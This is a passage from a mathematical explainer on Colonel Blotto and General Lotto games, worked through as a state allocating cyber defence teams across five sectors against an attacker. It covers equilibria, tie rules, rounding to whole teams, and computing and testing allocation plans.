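- In the trio, one group receives a random amount u, also uniform between 0 and 6. The next receives u + 3 if u is below 3, and u − 3 otherwise. The last receives whatever remains of the 9 teams.

Suppose that hospitals and banks form the pair and the draws are v = 1.5 and u = 2. The hospitals then get 1.5 teams, the banks 4.5, energy firms 2, local government 5 and small firms 2, for a total of 15. Over many draws, the amount each group gets is uniform between 0 and 6. This includes the remainder in the trio, which is 6 − 2u when u is below 3 and 12 − 2u otherwise, because each expression is spread evenly over the whole range.

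The attacker can also use the trio method. It picks three of the five groups at random and divides its 9 teams among them, so it attacks each group with probability 3/5, as the solution requires. The defender loses nothing if the attacker knows which groups form the pair, because the bound of 1.5 depends only on the marginal distributions. The values of u and v, however, must remain secret.

Any set of two or more groups can be split into pairs and trios, so the stronger side can always build its plan this way when r is above 2/n. The weaker side can do the same only if n × r is a whole number, as it is here (5 × 0.6 = 3). Otherwise it needs a more elaborate construction. Kovenock and Roberson note that a major part of Roberson's proof is showing that suitable joint distributions exist.

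Vu, Loiseau and Silva (2019), in *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games*, also regard this as the main difficulty in solving Blotto games. They offer a simpler method, based on independent uniform draws, that always respects the capacity. It comes closer to equilibrium as the number of groups grows, so it suits a state with 200 groups better than one with five.

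The marginal distributions are enough to calculate the expected score only because the score counts each group separately. If a state cared about the chance of losing three groups at once, the result would also depend on how it combined the amounts across groups. The amounts can also be fractions, so a state that can deploy only whole teams needs a different calculation.

### What an extra team is worth

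When the defender is the stronger side and r is at least 2/n, its expected loss is:

groups lost = n × attacker's capacity/(2 × defender's capacity)

When 15 defence teams face 9 attack teams, one more attack team raises the defender's expected loss by 5/30, or about 0.17 of a group. One more defence team lowers it by only about 0.1. To offset an extra attack team, the defender needs 1⅔ more defence teams, which keeps the ratio of attack to defence teams at 0.6.

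If the capacities are swapped, so that the defender has 9 teams and the attacker 15, the defender holds 1.5 groups on average and loses 3.5. The defender should now do as the attacker did before, choosing two groups by lot and giving them no teams. This is uncomfortable advice for a government, but spreading the teams evenly is much worse. An attacker that expects 1.8 teams on every group can send 3 to each and breach all five.

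An extra team is worth more to a defender who is behind. Against 15 attack teams, every team that the defender adds between 9 and 15 saves the same 0.17 of a group. Beyond 15, the return falls:

| Defence teams, against 15 attack teams | Groups lost on average | Saved by the last six teams |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.5 | |
| 15 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 21 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 27 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The theorem assumes that teams have no use outside the game, so both sides always commit all of them. Roberson and Kvasov remove that assumption, giving every team an alternative use and having both sides value each group equally. Suppose a group is worth as much as the other work v teams could do. With 15 defence teams against 9 attack teams, the last defence team saves an expected 0.1 of a group, so it is worth committing only if v is at least 10. If v is 6.4, the defender should commit 12 teams and use the other three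 elsewhere, although this raises its expected loss from 1.5 groups to 1.9. The attacker still commits all nine.

In this example the solution has the same form, with 12 in place of 15. The defender assigns each group an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 4.8 teams, and the attacker skips a group with probability 1 − 9/12 = 0.25. Roberson and Kvasov find that this correspondence with the ordinary game holds unless the two capacities are very unequal.

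### When one side is much weaker

The share r/2 depends on the weaker side being able to send up to 6 teams to a single group, which an attacker with 4.5 teams cannot do. With five groups, the uniform solution stops working when the attacker has fewer than 6 teams, that is, when the ratio is below 2/n = 0.4.

If the defender has 15 teams and the attacker has 4.5, the ratio of attack to defence is 0.3. The defender never needs more than 4.5 teams on a group, since that matches the attacker's entire force. In the solution, it commits exactly 4.5 teams to a group with probability 1/3, and otherwise draws a uniform amount between 0 and 4.5. The average is (1/3) × 4.5 + (2/3) × 2.25 = 3 teams per group, as its budget requires. The attacker picks two groups at random and divides its 4.5 teams between them, with every split equally likely.

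An attack with x teams now wins with probability (2/3) × x/4.5, for any x below 4.5. No matter how the attacker divides its force, it can breach at most two-thirds of a group on average, or 13.3% of the five groups. The formula gives the same result, 2/5 − 2/(25 × 0.3) = 0.133.

Ties matter here, although they did not in the running example. If the attacker sends all 4.5 teams to a group where the defender has exactly 4.5, Kovenock and Roberson award the group to the stronger side. Under the neutral rule, the defender should commit very slightly more than 4.5 instead. This takes almost no extra capacity, so the expected loss is practically the same.

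The solution changes again at a ratio of 0.25, where the attacker has 3.75 teams. Below that ratio, the defender can match the attacker's whole force on four groups and have some capacity left for the fifth. It never needs to leave a group empty, and Roberson and Kvasov point out that doing so would waste teams on another group. The uniform distribution starting at 0 therefore no longer works, and the solution uses a few fixed amounts.

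Suppose the attacker has 3.2 teams. The defender puts 3.2 teams on each of four groups and the remaining 2.2 on a fifth, chosen at random. The attacker sends all its teams to one group, also chosen at random. It hits the weak group one time in five, so the expected loss is 0.2 groups. Splitting the force in half would be useless, because 1.6 teams cannot beat 2.2.

The loss stays at 0.2 until the attacker has 3.33 teams. Then the defender's remainder for the fifth group falls below half of the attacker's force, and a split attack can succeed. With 3.4 attack teams, for example, the remainder is only 1.4. The solution for that case is as follows:

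1. The defender picks three groups by lot and puts 3.4 teams on each, which leaves 4.8 for the other two. It divides these as 3.4 and 1.4, as 2.4 and 2.4, or as 1.4 and 3.4, each with probability 1/3.
2. The attacker picks two groups by lot. It sends all 3.4 teams to one, all 3.4 to the other, or 1.7 to each, again with probability 1/3 for each option.

The expected loss rises to 0.27 of a group. It keeps rising in steps, at shorter and shorter intervals, and approaches 0.4 as the attacker's force approaches 3.75 teams. If the attacker has 3 teams or fewer, the defender can put 3 on every group and, if it wins ties, lose nothing.

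Estimates of the attacker's capacity therefore need more care near these thresholds. An error within the range of 3 to 3.33 teams makes no difference, but going from just below 3 teams to just above 3 raises the expected loss from zero to a fifth of a group.

### The number of groups

The number of groups hardly affects the share that a fairly strong attacker wins. At a ratio of 0.6, the attacker wins 30% of the groups when there are four or more, and 29.6% when there are three, because 0.6 is then below 2/n.

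A weak attacker gains more from having many targets. With a ratio of 0.3, the shares are:

| Number of equal groups | Share the attacker breaches |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0% |
| 4 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 13.3% |
| 6 | 14.8% |
| 7 or more | 15% |

With three groups, the defender's average per group is larger than the attacker's whole force, so it can match an attack on any group, but with seven the average is less than half of that force. Merging groups or keeping them separate can therefore decide whether a weak attacker wins anything. That choice should still depend on the test of shared protection, even if merging gives a better result.

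### The General Lotto game

The General Lotto game removes most of these complications by requiring each side to stay within its capacity only on average. A defender with a capacity of 15 teams may commit 20 on one occasion if it commits fewer on others. Each side can therefore draw the amounts for different groups independently.

According to Dziubiński, Roger Myerson defined the version with divisible capacity in 1993 without using this name, and Hart's 2008 paper introduced the whole-number version. Beale and Heselden had already used a game with average limits in 1962 to find approximate solutions to the Blotto game.

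With groups of equal value, the weaker side's expected share in General Lotto is r/2 at every ratio r from 0 to 1, and the stronger side's payoff is 1 − r. The proof given for 15 against 9 applies here too, because its two bounds use only the total each side commits and still hold if that total is an average. The marginal distributions are also the same, including at low ratios, since an attacker with an average of 4.5 teams may occasionally send 6 to one group.

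The two games compare as follows for five groups:

| Defender's capacity | Attacker's capacity | Capacity ratio | Groups lost in Blotto | Groups lost in General Lotto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 3.2 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 6 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 9 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 15 | 15 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
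| 9 | 15 | 0.60 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 4.5 | 15 | 0.30 | 4.33 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 4.50 |

The Colonel Blotto and General Lotto results agree whenever the ratio of the weaker side's force to the stronger side's is at least 2/n, where n is the number of groups. Below that, General Lotto overstates how many groups the weaker side wins, because it allows that side to put more force on a single group than it has in total. This is a safe error for a strong defender, since it overstates the loss. A weak defender should be more careful with the Lotto figure. If 3 defending teams face 15 attacking teams across five groups, the figure implies that half a group survives on average, but a capable attacker could take all five.

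The difference is never more than half a group, and it is largest when the weaker side's whole capacity equals the stronger side's average per group, as with 3 against 15 across five groups. Half a group is 10% of the total with five groups, but only 1% with 50. With 50 groups, the two games also agree whenever the weaker side has at least 4% of the stronger side's capacity, so the simpler formula is accurate for almost every attacker worth modelling.

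General Lotto can also be more realistic than Blotto. A government that pays outside firms for emergency help may have a yearly budget but no strict weekly limit, so its capacity is fixed only on average. Blotto better describes a state that has 15 teams and cannot hire more.

General Lotto appeals to most analysts mainly because it is easier to solve than Blotto. Paarporn and Marden point out that it has closed-form solutions for any combination of capacities and group values, while Blotto has them only in special cases. Many of the more complicated recent models therefore start from General Lotto.

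A solution to General Lotto is also a solution to Blotto if both sides can carry it out with allocations that exactly use up their capacities. Every Blotto strategy is also allowed in Lotto, so if neither side can gain by changing strategy in Lotto, neither can in Blotto. The pair and trio method produces such allocations for 15 against 9. Hart used the same condition for whole units, where it is harder to meet because each amount must also be a whole number.

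## Rounding capacities to whole teams

With divisible capacity, one draw from the defender's equilibrium plan sends 1.5 teams to the hospitals, 4.5 to the banks, 2 to the energy firms, 5 to local government and 2 to the small firms. A state that can only send whole teams cannot carry this out. Rounding both halves up takes 16 teams when the state has 15, and rounding both down leaves one team unused. Splitting a team seldom helps, because if it has only one senior investigator, one half will have none.

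Capacities can come out as fractions too. If some intelligence reports credit the rival with nine attack teams and others with ten, the best estimate may be 9.4. Capacities that round to 15 and 9 can have a ratio anywhere from 8.5/15.5 (0.55) to 9.5/14.5 (0.66). In the divisible game, the expected loss over that range goes from 1.37 to 1.64 groups. Coarser units make the problem worse. A state that counted in squads of five teams would turn 15 against 9 into 3 against 1.8, round the 1.8 up to 2 and get a ratio of 0.67. With three squads for five groups, it would also always leave at least two groups undefended.

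Whole teams also make ties common. In the whole-number equilibrium below, the two sides tie on one group in five.

### The exact equilibrium for 15 teams against 9

The defender divides its 15 teams as 5-5-3-1-1 with probability 2/3 and as 5-3-3-3-1 with probability 1/3. It then assigns the portions to the groups at random. The attacker always divides its nine teams as 5-3-1-0-0 and assigns the portions at random.

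Under the defender's plan, each group has 1, 3 or 5 teams with equal probability. For example, the chance of five teams is 2/3 × 2/5 from the first allocation plus 1/3 × 1/5 from the other, which makes 1/3. Under the attacker's plan, a group faces no attack with probability 2/5, and 1, 3 or 5 teams with probability 1/5 each. These probabilities give the expected result for any number of teams that either side might send to a group, counting a tie as half:

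| Teams committed to a group | Expected breaches, if the attacker commits them | Expected groups held, if the defender commits them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4/6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.0 |

Each of the first six attack teams on a group adds 1/6 of a breach, and further teams add nothing. Nine teams therefore breach at most 9/6 = 1.5 groups, however the attacker divides them. The defender's expected result on a group is 0.4 plus 0.1 for each team there, or 0.2 if the group has no teams, so fifteen teams over five groups hold at most 5 × 0.4 + 15 × 0.1 = 3.5 groups. Together, these limits fix the defender's expected loss at 1.5 groups, the same as in the divisible game.

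The defender has other optimal plans. It can play 5-5-3-1-1 with probability 5/6 and 3-3-3-3-3 with probability 1/6, because each group again gets 1, 3 or 5 teams with equal probability. The even spread loses two groups when the attacker expects it, but does no harm when played unpredictably one time in six. In *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game*, Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski (2024) prove a similar general result. When the two sides have equal capacities that divide evenly among an even number of groups, any allocation that gives no group more than twice the average appears in some equilibrium strategy. So an auditor can seldom say that one week's allocation was a mistake without looking at how often the state uses each allocation.

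The defender's guarantees in the table do not depend on the number of attack teams, and the same plan is optimal against any attacker with 4 to 15 teams. An error in estimating the attacker's strength changes the expected loss by 1/6 of a group per attack team, but not the defender's best plan.

### What a tie is worth

With these strategies, an average of one of the five groups ends in a tie, which the neutral rule counts as half a loss. If both sides kept their plans, giving the defender all ties would reduce the average loss from 1.5 groups to 1, and giving them to the attacker would raise it to 2.

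Neither figure is an equilibrium result, because the sides would change their plans. When the defender wins ties, the attacker does better with even numbers. Two teams beat a group with one defender, four beat a group with three, and 4-2-2-0-0, with a team to spare, breaches 1.33 groups on average against the defender's old plan. The analyst has to solve the game again for each rule:

| Tie rule | Groups lost if both sides keep the neutral plans | Groups lost in equilibrium |
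|---|---|---|
| Defender wins ties | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| A tie counts as half | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Attacker wins ties | 2.00 | 1.80 |

If the defender wins ties, its best plan gives each group each number of teams from 0 to 6 with probability 1/7. A group attacked by x teams, up to 7, then falls with probability x/7, so nine attack teams breach at most 9/7 ≈ 1.29 groups on average. To use exactly 15 teams, the defender divides 6 between two groups, with every split equally likely. The other three groups get 0-3-6, 1-4-4, 2-5-2, 3-6-0, 4-0-5, 5-1-3 or 6-2-1, also with equal probability. The attacker can guarantee itself an average of 9/7 by splitting its teams 5-4 with probability 3/7, 6-3 with probability 2/7, and 6-2-1 or 3-2-2-1-1 with probability 1/7 each, then assigning the portions to groups at random.

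If the attacker wins ties, the defender's best plan is the shuffled 5-4-3-2-1, which was slightly worse under the neutral rule. Sending x teams to a group breaches it with probability x/5, so the attacker's nine teams can breach at most 9/5 = 1.8 groups on average. The attacker achieves this average by shuffling 5-4-0-0-0 with probability 3/5, and 3-3-2-1-0 and 3-2-2-1-1 with probability 1/5 each.

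The tie rule has such a large effect because it represents small differences in skill. Suppose one attack team offsets only 0.95 of a defence team. Four attack teams then lose to four defence teams but still beat three, as if the defender won ties, so the loss is 1.29 groups. If one attack team instead offsets 1.05 defence teams, the attacker wins when the numbers are equal, and the loss is 1.8. In the divisible game, the losses are 1.43 and 1.58 respectively. With few teams, a difference in quality too small for any exercise to detect can therefore change the expected loss by half a group. An analyst who uses the neutral rule should also report the results under the other two rules.

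The choice of tie rule matters less when the two sides have equal capacities, as Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski explain. If 15 teams face 15, each side can commit any number from 0 to 6 to a group with equal probability. The chance of a tie is then 1/7 whatever number the opponent chooses, so a new tie rule changes the payoff of all the opponent's options by the same amount and gives it no reason to change its allocation. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski prove this for rules that treat both sides alike, including the rule that both sides lose a tied group. The tie rule can still change the expected result. In their main example, two sides with 120 units each contest six groups under that rule, and each expects to win 120/41 groups, or about 2.93, instead of the 3 it would expect if ties counted as half.

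### An attacker who can split its teams

The whole-number equilibrium assumes that the attacker must also allocate whole teams. That may be false, because a rival can move single hackers between targets more easily than a state can break up an accredited response team.

If the attacker can split teams, the 1-3-5 plan is no better for the defender than putting three teams everywhere. With eight teams, the attacker can send 3.2 to one group and 1.2 to each of the other four. The 3.2 teams beat a defence of 1 or 3, and each 1.2 beats a defence of 1, so the attacker breaches 2/3 + 4 × 1/3 = 2 groups on average. The shuffled 5-4-3-2-1 plan never loses more than 1.6 groups on average, whether or not the attacker splits its teams. A state that doesn't know whether the attacker can split teams can choose the shuffled plan, accepting an average loss 0.1 of a group higher against whole teams to avoid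 the risk of losing an extra half a group if the attacker splits them.

Choosing a smaller unit does not always remove this weakness. Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, construct a case with two groups and capacities in the ratio 3 to 2. In its smallest version, nine defence teams face six attack teams. The defender plays 2-7 and 6-3 with probability 1/3 each, and 4-5 and 7-2 with probability 1/6 each. The attacker plays 0-6, 3-3 or 6-0 with equal probability. In whole teams this is an exact equilibrium, and the attacker breaches 2/3 of a group on average. If it can split a team, it can play 2.5-3.5 and breach 5/6 of a group on average. Bichler and Ghosh prove that, however small the unit, there are equilibria in which the attacker can still gain a sixth of a group by splitting units. Recounting the teams as 90 units against 60, or 900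 against 600, therefore offers no protection by itself.

The problem depends on which equilibrium the defender picks. In this example the defender could also play 1-8, 4-5 and 7-2 with equal probability. The first group's portions are then three teams apart, which equals the defender's lead over the attacker, and no attack breaches more than 2/3 of a group, even if teams can be split. Bichler and Ghosh note that it is not obvious how to find such a repair in general. It is safest to test any whole-number plan against attacks just above each amount it uses.

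The same spacing solves most two-group games. Let k be how many whole times the stronger side's lead fits into its capacity. With nine teams against six, the lead is 3 and k is 3. The stronger side's payoff is 1/k as long as the remainder is at least two less than the lead, and dividing the capacities more finely does not change it. Brethouwer, van Ginkel and Lindelauf (2024), in *General Lotto Games with Scouts*, likewise report that the two-group payoff is generally the same with whole and divisible units. One exception is five defence teams against two attack teams, where the lead is 3 and the remainder is 2. With divisible teams, the defender puts 2.5 on each group and loses nothing. With whole teams, one group gets only 2, and the attacker ties there half the time, so the expected loss is a quarter of a group.

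### When rounding changes the answer

Rounding a capacity to whole teams can produce a loss in the model that would not occur with the exact capacities. Suppose three groups are at risk, the defender has 8 units and the attacker 2.6, and the defender wins ties. If units are divisible, the defender can put 2⅔ on each group. That is more than the attacker's entire force, so the defender loses nothing.

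Rounding the attacker's capacity up from 2.6 units to 3 puts the defender at risk. The defender has 8 units and would need 9 to put 3 on every group, so at least one group has 2 or fewer. An attacker who sends all 3 units to a randomly chosen group finds one of these weaker groups at least a third of the time. The defender can hold the expected loss to one third of a group by giving 3 units to two groups and 2 to the third, choosing the third at random. A minister might fund a ninth unit to remove a risk created entirely by rounding.

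In half-units, the game is 16 against 5.2. If 5.2 is rounded to 5, the attack fails everywhere, because the defender can play 6-5-5 and match it on every group. This restores the correct answer of zero, but only because 5.2 happens to round down. A cautious analyst who rounds it up to 6 gets the loss of one third again. In tenths of a unit, the game is 80 against 26, so no rounding is necessary, and the defender can hold every group with 27-27-26. This result still depends on the tie rule. If ties counted as half, the attacker would gain a sixth of a group from the one group with exactly 26.

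Rounding down can also hide a loss. Suppose a defender has 9 units to protect three groups and the attacker has 3.3. Rounding the attacker's capacity to 3 makes 3-3-3 look like a perfect defence, but the attacker can actually put 3.3 units on any one group and beat it. The best the defender can do is put 3.3 units on each of two groups and 2.4 on the third, chosen at random, which loses a third of a group on average.

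Both examples lie close to the threshold at which the attacker's whole force equals the defender's average per group. The divisible game's other thresholds are at capacity ratios of 1/(n − 1) and 2/n. With 15 defence teams over five groups, four attack teams give a ratio between those two. They breach 0.67 of a group if neither side can split its teams and 0.5 if both can. Six attack teams bring the ratio to 2/n and breach one group in both games. Above that ratio, requiring whole teams usually changes the result by only a hundredth or two of a group, provided that ties count as half.

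### Hart's method

Hart found the whole-number equilibria for equal capacities by moving the problem through two simpler games.

In the Colonel Lotto game, each side divides its capacity into portions without saying which group gets which portion, and chance then matches the portions. With n groups and portions d₁ to dₙ and a₁ to aₙ, the defender's payoff is the average over all possible pairings:

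payoff = (1/n²) × [sum over every i and j of sign(dᵢ − aⱼ)]

If the defender splits its teams 5-5-3-1-1 and the attacker splits its teams 5-3-1-0-0, the defender wins 15 of the 25 pairings, ties 5 and loses 5, so its payoff is (15 − 5)/25 = 0.4. Colonel Lotto has the same value as Colonel Blotto because, once one side has shuffled its portions over the groups, only the sizes of the other side's portions matter.

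The next step is the whole-number version of the General Lotto game, in which each side picks a probability distribution over whole numbers, with an average of 3 for the defender and 1.8 for the attacker. Because the defender's average is a whole number, its payoff is 0.4, the same as with divisible teams. The defender's only optimal distribution gives 1, 3 and 5 equal probability.

The defender draws only odd numbers so that no group is ever empty. If it drew any whole number from 0 to 6 instead, also with an average of 3, one group in seven would be empty. The neutral rule would count half a loss for each empty group to which the attacker also sent nothing, and the attacker's best attack would then breach 1.64 groups.

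The last step is to check that the General Lotto solution is feasible, meaning that allocations using exactly the available capacity can produce it. A feasible solution carries over to Blotto, as in the divisible game, but the allocations must now consist of whole numbers. Hart showed when this is possible for a side whose capacity divides evenly among the groups. The distribution on odd numbers is feasible only if the capacity and the number of groups are both odd or both even. For example, five odd numbers cannot add up to 20. The distribution on even numbers is feasible only if the capacity is even.

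For 15 teams and five groups, both odd numbers, the construction splits the groups into a trio and a pair. The trio gets 1, 3 and 5 teams by lot, and the pair gets 1-5, 3-3 or 5-1, each with probability 1/3. An official could make both draws with slips of paper. The result is the equilibrium plan given above, with portions of 5-5-3-1-1 two times out of three and 5-3-3-3-1 otherwise.

### Which capacities have a formula

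Hart solved the game for equal capacities, and for unequal ones when the weaker side has more than n times the stronger side's average per group, with that average rounded down to a whole number. This condition covers only near-equal sides. For example, if the stronger side has 18 teams and there are five groups, the weaker side must have 16 or 17. Dziubiński extended the method to most of the range below that.

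In what follows, S is the stronger side's capacity, W is the weaker side's, n is the number of groups, and R is the remainder when S is divided by n. If R is zero, and S and n are both odd or both even, the stronger side's payoff has a simple formula for any W of at least 2S/n − 2:

payoff = 1 − W/S

With 15 teams and five groups, this holds for every W from 4 upwards. From 6 upwards it is also the payoff in the divisible game. If R is not zero, the stronger side cannot spread its teams evenly, and an opponent with an even number of teams benefits:

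payoff = 1 − W/S − (W/S) × R(n − R)/[(S − R)(S + n − R)]

This holds for even W from twice the stronger side's rounded-down average up to n times that average. An opponent with an odd number of teams benefits less. The weaker side's best distribution uses only even amounts, which cannot add up to an odd total, so at least one group must get an odd amount. Dziubiński solved this case with a version of General Lotto that forces the weaker side to use odd numbers some of the time. The payoff is the one above plus a further term:

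min(R, n − R)/[(S − R)(S + n − R)]

The paper gives this term as the larger of R and n − R, but its strategies produce the smaller, as the game between 16 defending teams and 9 attacking teams shows. The defender plays 6-5-3-1-1 with probability 1/2, 5-4-3-3-1 with probability 1/3 and 5-5-3-2-1 with probability 1/6, and loses at most 1.42 groups on average. The attacker plays 6-2-1 and 5-4 with probability 1/3 each, and 6-3 and 4-3-2 with probability 1/6 each, and breaches at least 1.42 on average. With the larger number, the formula would give 1.39. The correction also removes the basis for the paper's suggestion that an opponent with an odd number of teams can leave the stronger side usefully better off than in the divisible game.

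Against nine attack teams and over five groups, the results are:

| Defence teams | Groups lost with whole teams | Groups lost with divisible teams |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 16 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| 17 | 1.33 | 1.32 |
| 18 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| 19 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| 20 | Between 1.13 and 1.19 | 1.13 |

The table gives a range for 20 teams because the formulas do not cover that case. Dziubiński's summary lists such cases as solved, but the theorem for capacities that divide evenly requires S and n to be both odd or both even, and here S is 20 and n is 5. The upper limit comes from leaving one team unassigned, and the lower limit is what the attacker can guarantee itself.

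At the other extreme, the solution is trivial if the weaker side has fewer teams than the stronger side's average per group, rounded down. A defender with fifteen teams and five groups can put three teams on each group, and an attacker with one or two teams wins nothing. An attacker with exactly three teams can tie on one group by sending them all there. Dziubiński gives a payoff of 1 − (n − R)/n² for this case, which is 0.8 here and equivalent to losing half a group. But the defender can do better by assigning 4, 4, 4, 2 and 1 teams to the groups at random. The attacker then breaches at most 0.4 of a group on average, whether it keeps its three teams together or splits them 2-1.

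Between the borderline and the range of the formulas lies a gap with no general solution. Dziubiński leaves open every W that is larger than the rounded-down average but smaller than twice the number one below the rounded-up average. Six cases with three groups are also open: 7 against 5, 13 against 9 or 11, and 19 against 13, 15 or 17. For a state with five groups, the position is:

| | 15 defence teams | 16 defence teams | 20 defence teams |
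|---|---|---|---|
| Attack teams too few to win anything | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Borderline case | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| No formula | None | 4–5 | 5–19 |
| Formula known | 4–15 | 6–16 | 20 |

If the attacker is the stronger side, the same table applies with the roles exchanged. Where the answer is "No formula", a computer can still solve a particular case, because any game with whole teams is finite. However, Brethouwer and colleagues describe the whole-number game as very demanding to compute in general.

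### A procedure for rounding

An analyst can avoid most of these errors by working through the following steps:

1. Choose as the unit the smallest deployment that does useful work, and find out whether the rival is bound by the same unit.
2. Write down both capacities in that unit with their fractions, and solve the divisible game for comparison.
3. Round against the defender, with its own capacity down and the attacker's up, and solve the whole-number game. Then round the other way and solve it again.
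4. Repeat both calculations with ties going to the defender and with ties going to the attacker, unless the tie rule is certain.
5. If the results are close, use the plan from the pessimistic case. If they are far apart, compare the capacities with the nearest threshold before choosing a finer unit.
6. Test the plan against attacks slightly above each amount that it uses.

Suppose the estimates are 15.3 defence teams and 9.4 attack teams, with five groups and neutral ties. The divisible game gives a loss of 1.54 groups. Rounding against the defender gives 15 teams against 10 and a loss of 1.67, and rounding in its favour gives 16 against 9 and a loss of 1.42. No threshold is near, so the difference between the last two losses, a quarter of a group, is a fair estimate of how much rounding can change the result. The state can tell its ministers to expect a loss of about one and a half groups.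 It can play the 1-3-5 plan, or the shuffled 5-4-3-2-1 plan if the rival can split its teams.

The case of 8 units against 2.6 is different. Rounding 2.6 down gives no loss and rounding it up gives a loss of a third of a group, whether the rounding is to whole units or half-units. The best estimate puts the loss at zero because 2.6 is below the threshold of 2.67. But an intelligence estimate is unlikely to be accurate to within 0.07 of a unit, so a government should plan for the possible loss. A ninth unit would raise the threshold to 3, leaving a margin large enough to allow for error in the estimate.

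## Computing an allocation plan for larger cases

No formula gives the exact loss when 20 defence teams face nine attack teams over five groups. Standard software can compute it, because a Blotto game with whole teams can be written as a linear programme. A linear programme minimises or maximises a quantity under constraints that only multiply the unknowns by known numbers and add the results.

### The linear programme

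The unknowns are L, the number of groups the defender loses on average against the worst attack, and p(x), the probability that the defender plays allocation x. Let loss(x, y) be the number of groups lost when the defender plays x and the attacker plays y, with a tie counting as half. The programme minimises L under these constraints:

1. p(x) ≥ 0 for every defender allocation x
2. sum over all x of p(x) = 1
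3. sum over all x of p(x) × loss(x, y) ≤ L, for every attacker allocation y

Lines 1 and 2 make the numbers p(x) a proper mixed strategy. Line 3 stands for one constraint per attack, each requiring that the attack breach at most L groups on average. The solver finds the smallest L that satisfies every constraint. Only the attacker's fixed allocations need constraints, because a mixed attack's result is an average of the results of fixed allocations and so cannot exceed the best of them.

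The attacker's mirror-image programme maximises the number of breaches the attacker can guarantee. By the minimax theorem, both programmes have the same optimal value, and most solvers report both sides' strategies together.

Larger cases are difficult to compute because the number of possible allocations grows quickly. There are (N + n − 1)!/(N! × (n − 1)!) ways to divide N teams among n groups. With five groups, that gives 3,876 allocations for 15 teams and 715 for nine teams, so the running example has 3,876 probabilities and 715 attack constraints. A solver can handle that, but 30 teams over 20 groups have about 19 trillion allocations.

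When all groups have the same value, the order of the portions does not matter, as in the Colonel Lotto game, so 5-4-3-2-1 and 1-2-3-4-5 count as one pattern. The 15 defence teams then have 84 patterns and the nine attack teams have 23. With 30 teams and 20 groups, there are only 5,507 patterns.

For 20 defence teams against nine, the table is 192 patterns by 23, and one solution is:

| Side | Portions, assigned by lot | Probability |
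|---|---|---|
| Defender | 7-5-5-2-1 | 1/3 |
| Defender | 7-5-4-3-1 | 1/3 |
| Defender | 7-6-3-3-1 | 1/4 |
| Defender | 8-7-3-1-1 | 1/12 |
| Attacker | 7-2-0-0-0 | 1/2 |
| Attacker | 5-4-0-0-0 | 1/3 |
| Attacker | 6-3-0-0-0 | 1/6 |

The defender's plan keeps the average loss to at most 17/15 groups, and the attacker's plan guarantees an average of at least 17/15 breaches, so the exact average loss is 17/15, or about 1.133. If teams could be divided, it would be 1.125, but whole teams cannot reach that here because five odd portions cannot add up to 20. Every allocation in the plan has exactly one even portion.

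### When order matters

If the hospitals count double and are listed first, 5-4-3-2-1 protects far more than 1-2-3-4-5, and assigning the portions by lot wastes teams. The shortcut still works among groups of equal value. If only the hospitals differ in value, each option is a number of teams for the hospitals and a pattern for the other four groups, and the table is 295 by 71. If all five values differ, the table needs all 3,876 allocations and all 715 attacks.

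Large games remain solvable because the total score is the sum of the scores for each group. The expected score therefore depends only on the marginal distributions, as in the divisible game. For 15 teams and five groups, these distributions consist of 80 probabilities, one for each group and each number of teams from 0 to 15.

### Testing a proposed plan

The same fact gives a quick way to test any plan by computing the worst that an attacker who knows the plan's probabilities can do.

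Suppose an official draws up two rosters, 5-4-3-2-1 and 1-2-3-4-5, and tosses a coin each week to choose between them. The hospitals and the small firms then have one team or five, the banks and local government have two or four, and the energy firms always have three. The first step is to work out the expected number of breaches from each size of attack on each group:

| Attack teams sent | Hospitals or small firms | Banks or local government | Energy firms |
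|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the groups had different values, the analyst would multiply each column by its group's value. The second step finds the best division of nine teams by dynamic programming, a method that solves small versions of a problem first and builds the larger ones from them. Let best(i, t) be the most that t attack teams can gain from the first i groups, and gainᵢ(a) the entry in the table for a teams on group i. Then:

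best(i, t) = the largest value, over a from 0 to t, of best(i − 1, t − a) + gainᵢ(a)

| Groups included so far | 1 team | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| and banks | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| and energy firms | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
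| and local government | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| and small firms | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 2 |

The last entry shows that the attacker can breach two groups on average. One way is to send five teams to the banks and four to the energy firms, which beats both rosters every week. The coin toss is no better for the defender than placing three teams at every group. Randomly assigning the same portions across all the groups would reduce the loss to 1.6.

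The test takes 275 small comparisons here. With 30 attack teams and 20 groups, it takes about 10,000, even though there are 19 trillion possible attacks. If the attacker can split its teams, the analyst should run the test a second time with one fewer attack team and every tie going to the attacker, because the attacker can divide the team left out into small fractions and use them to win the tied groups.

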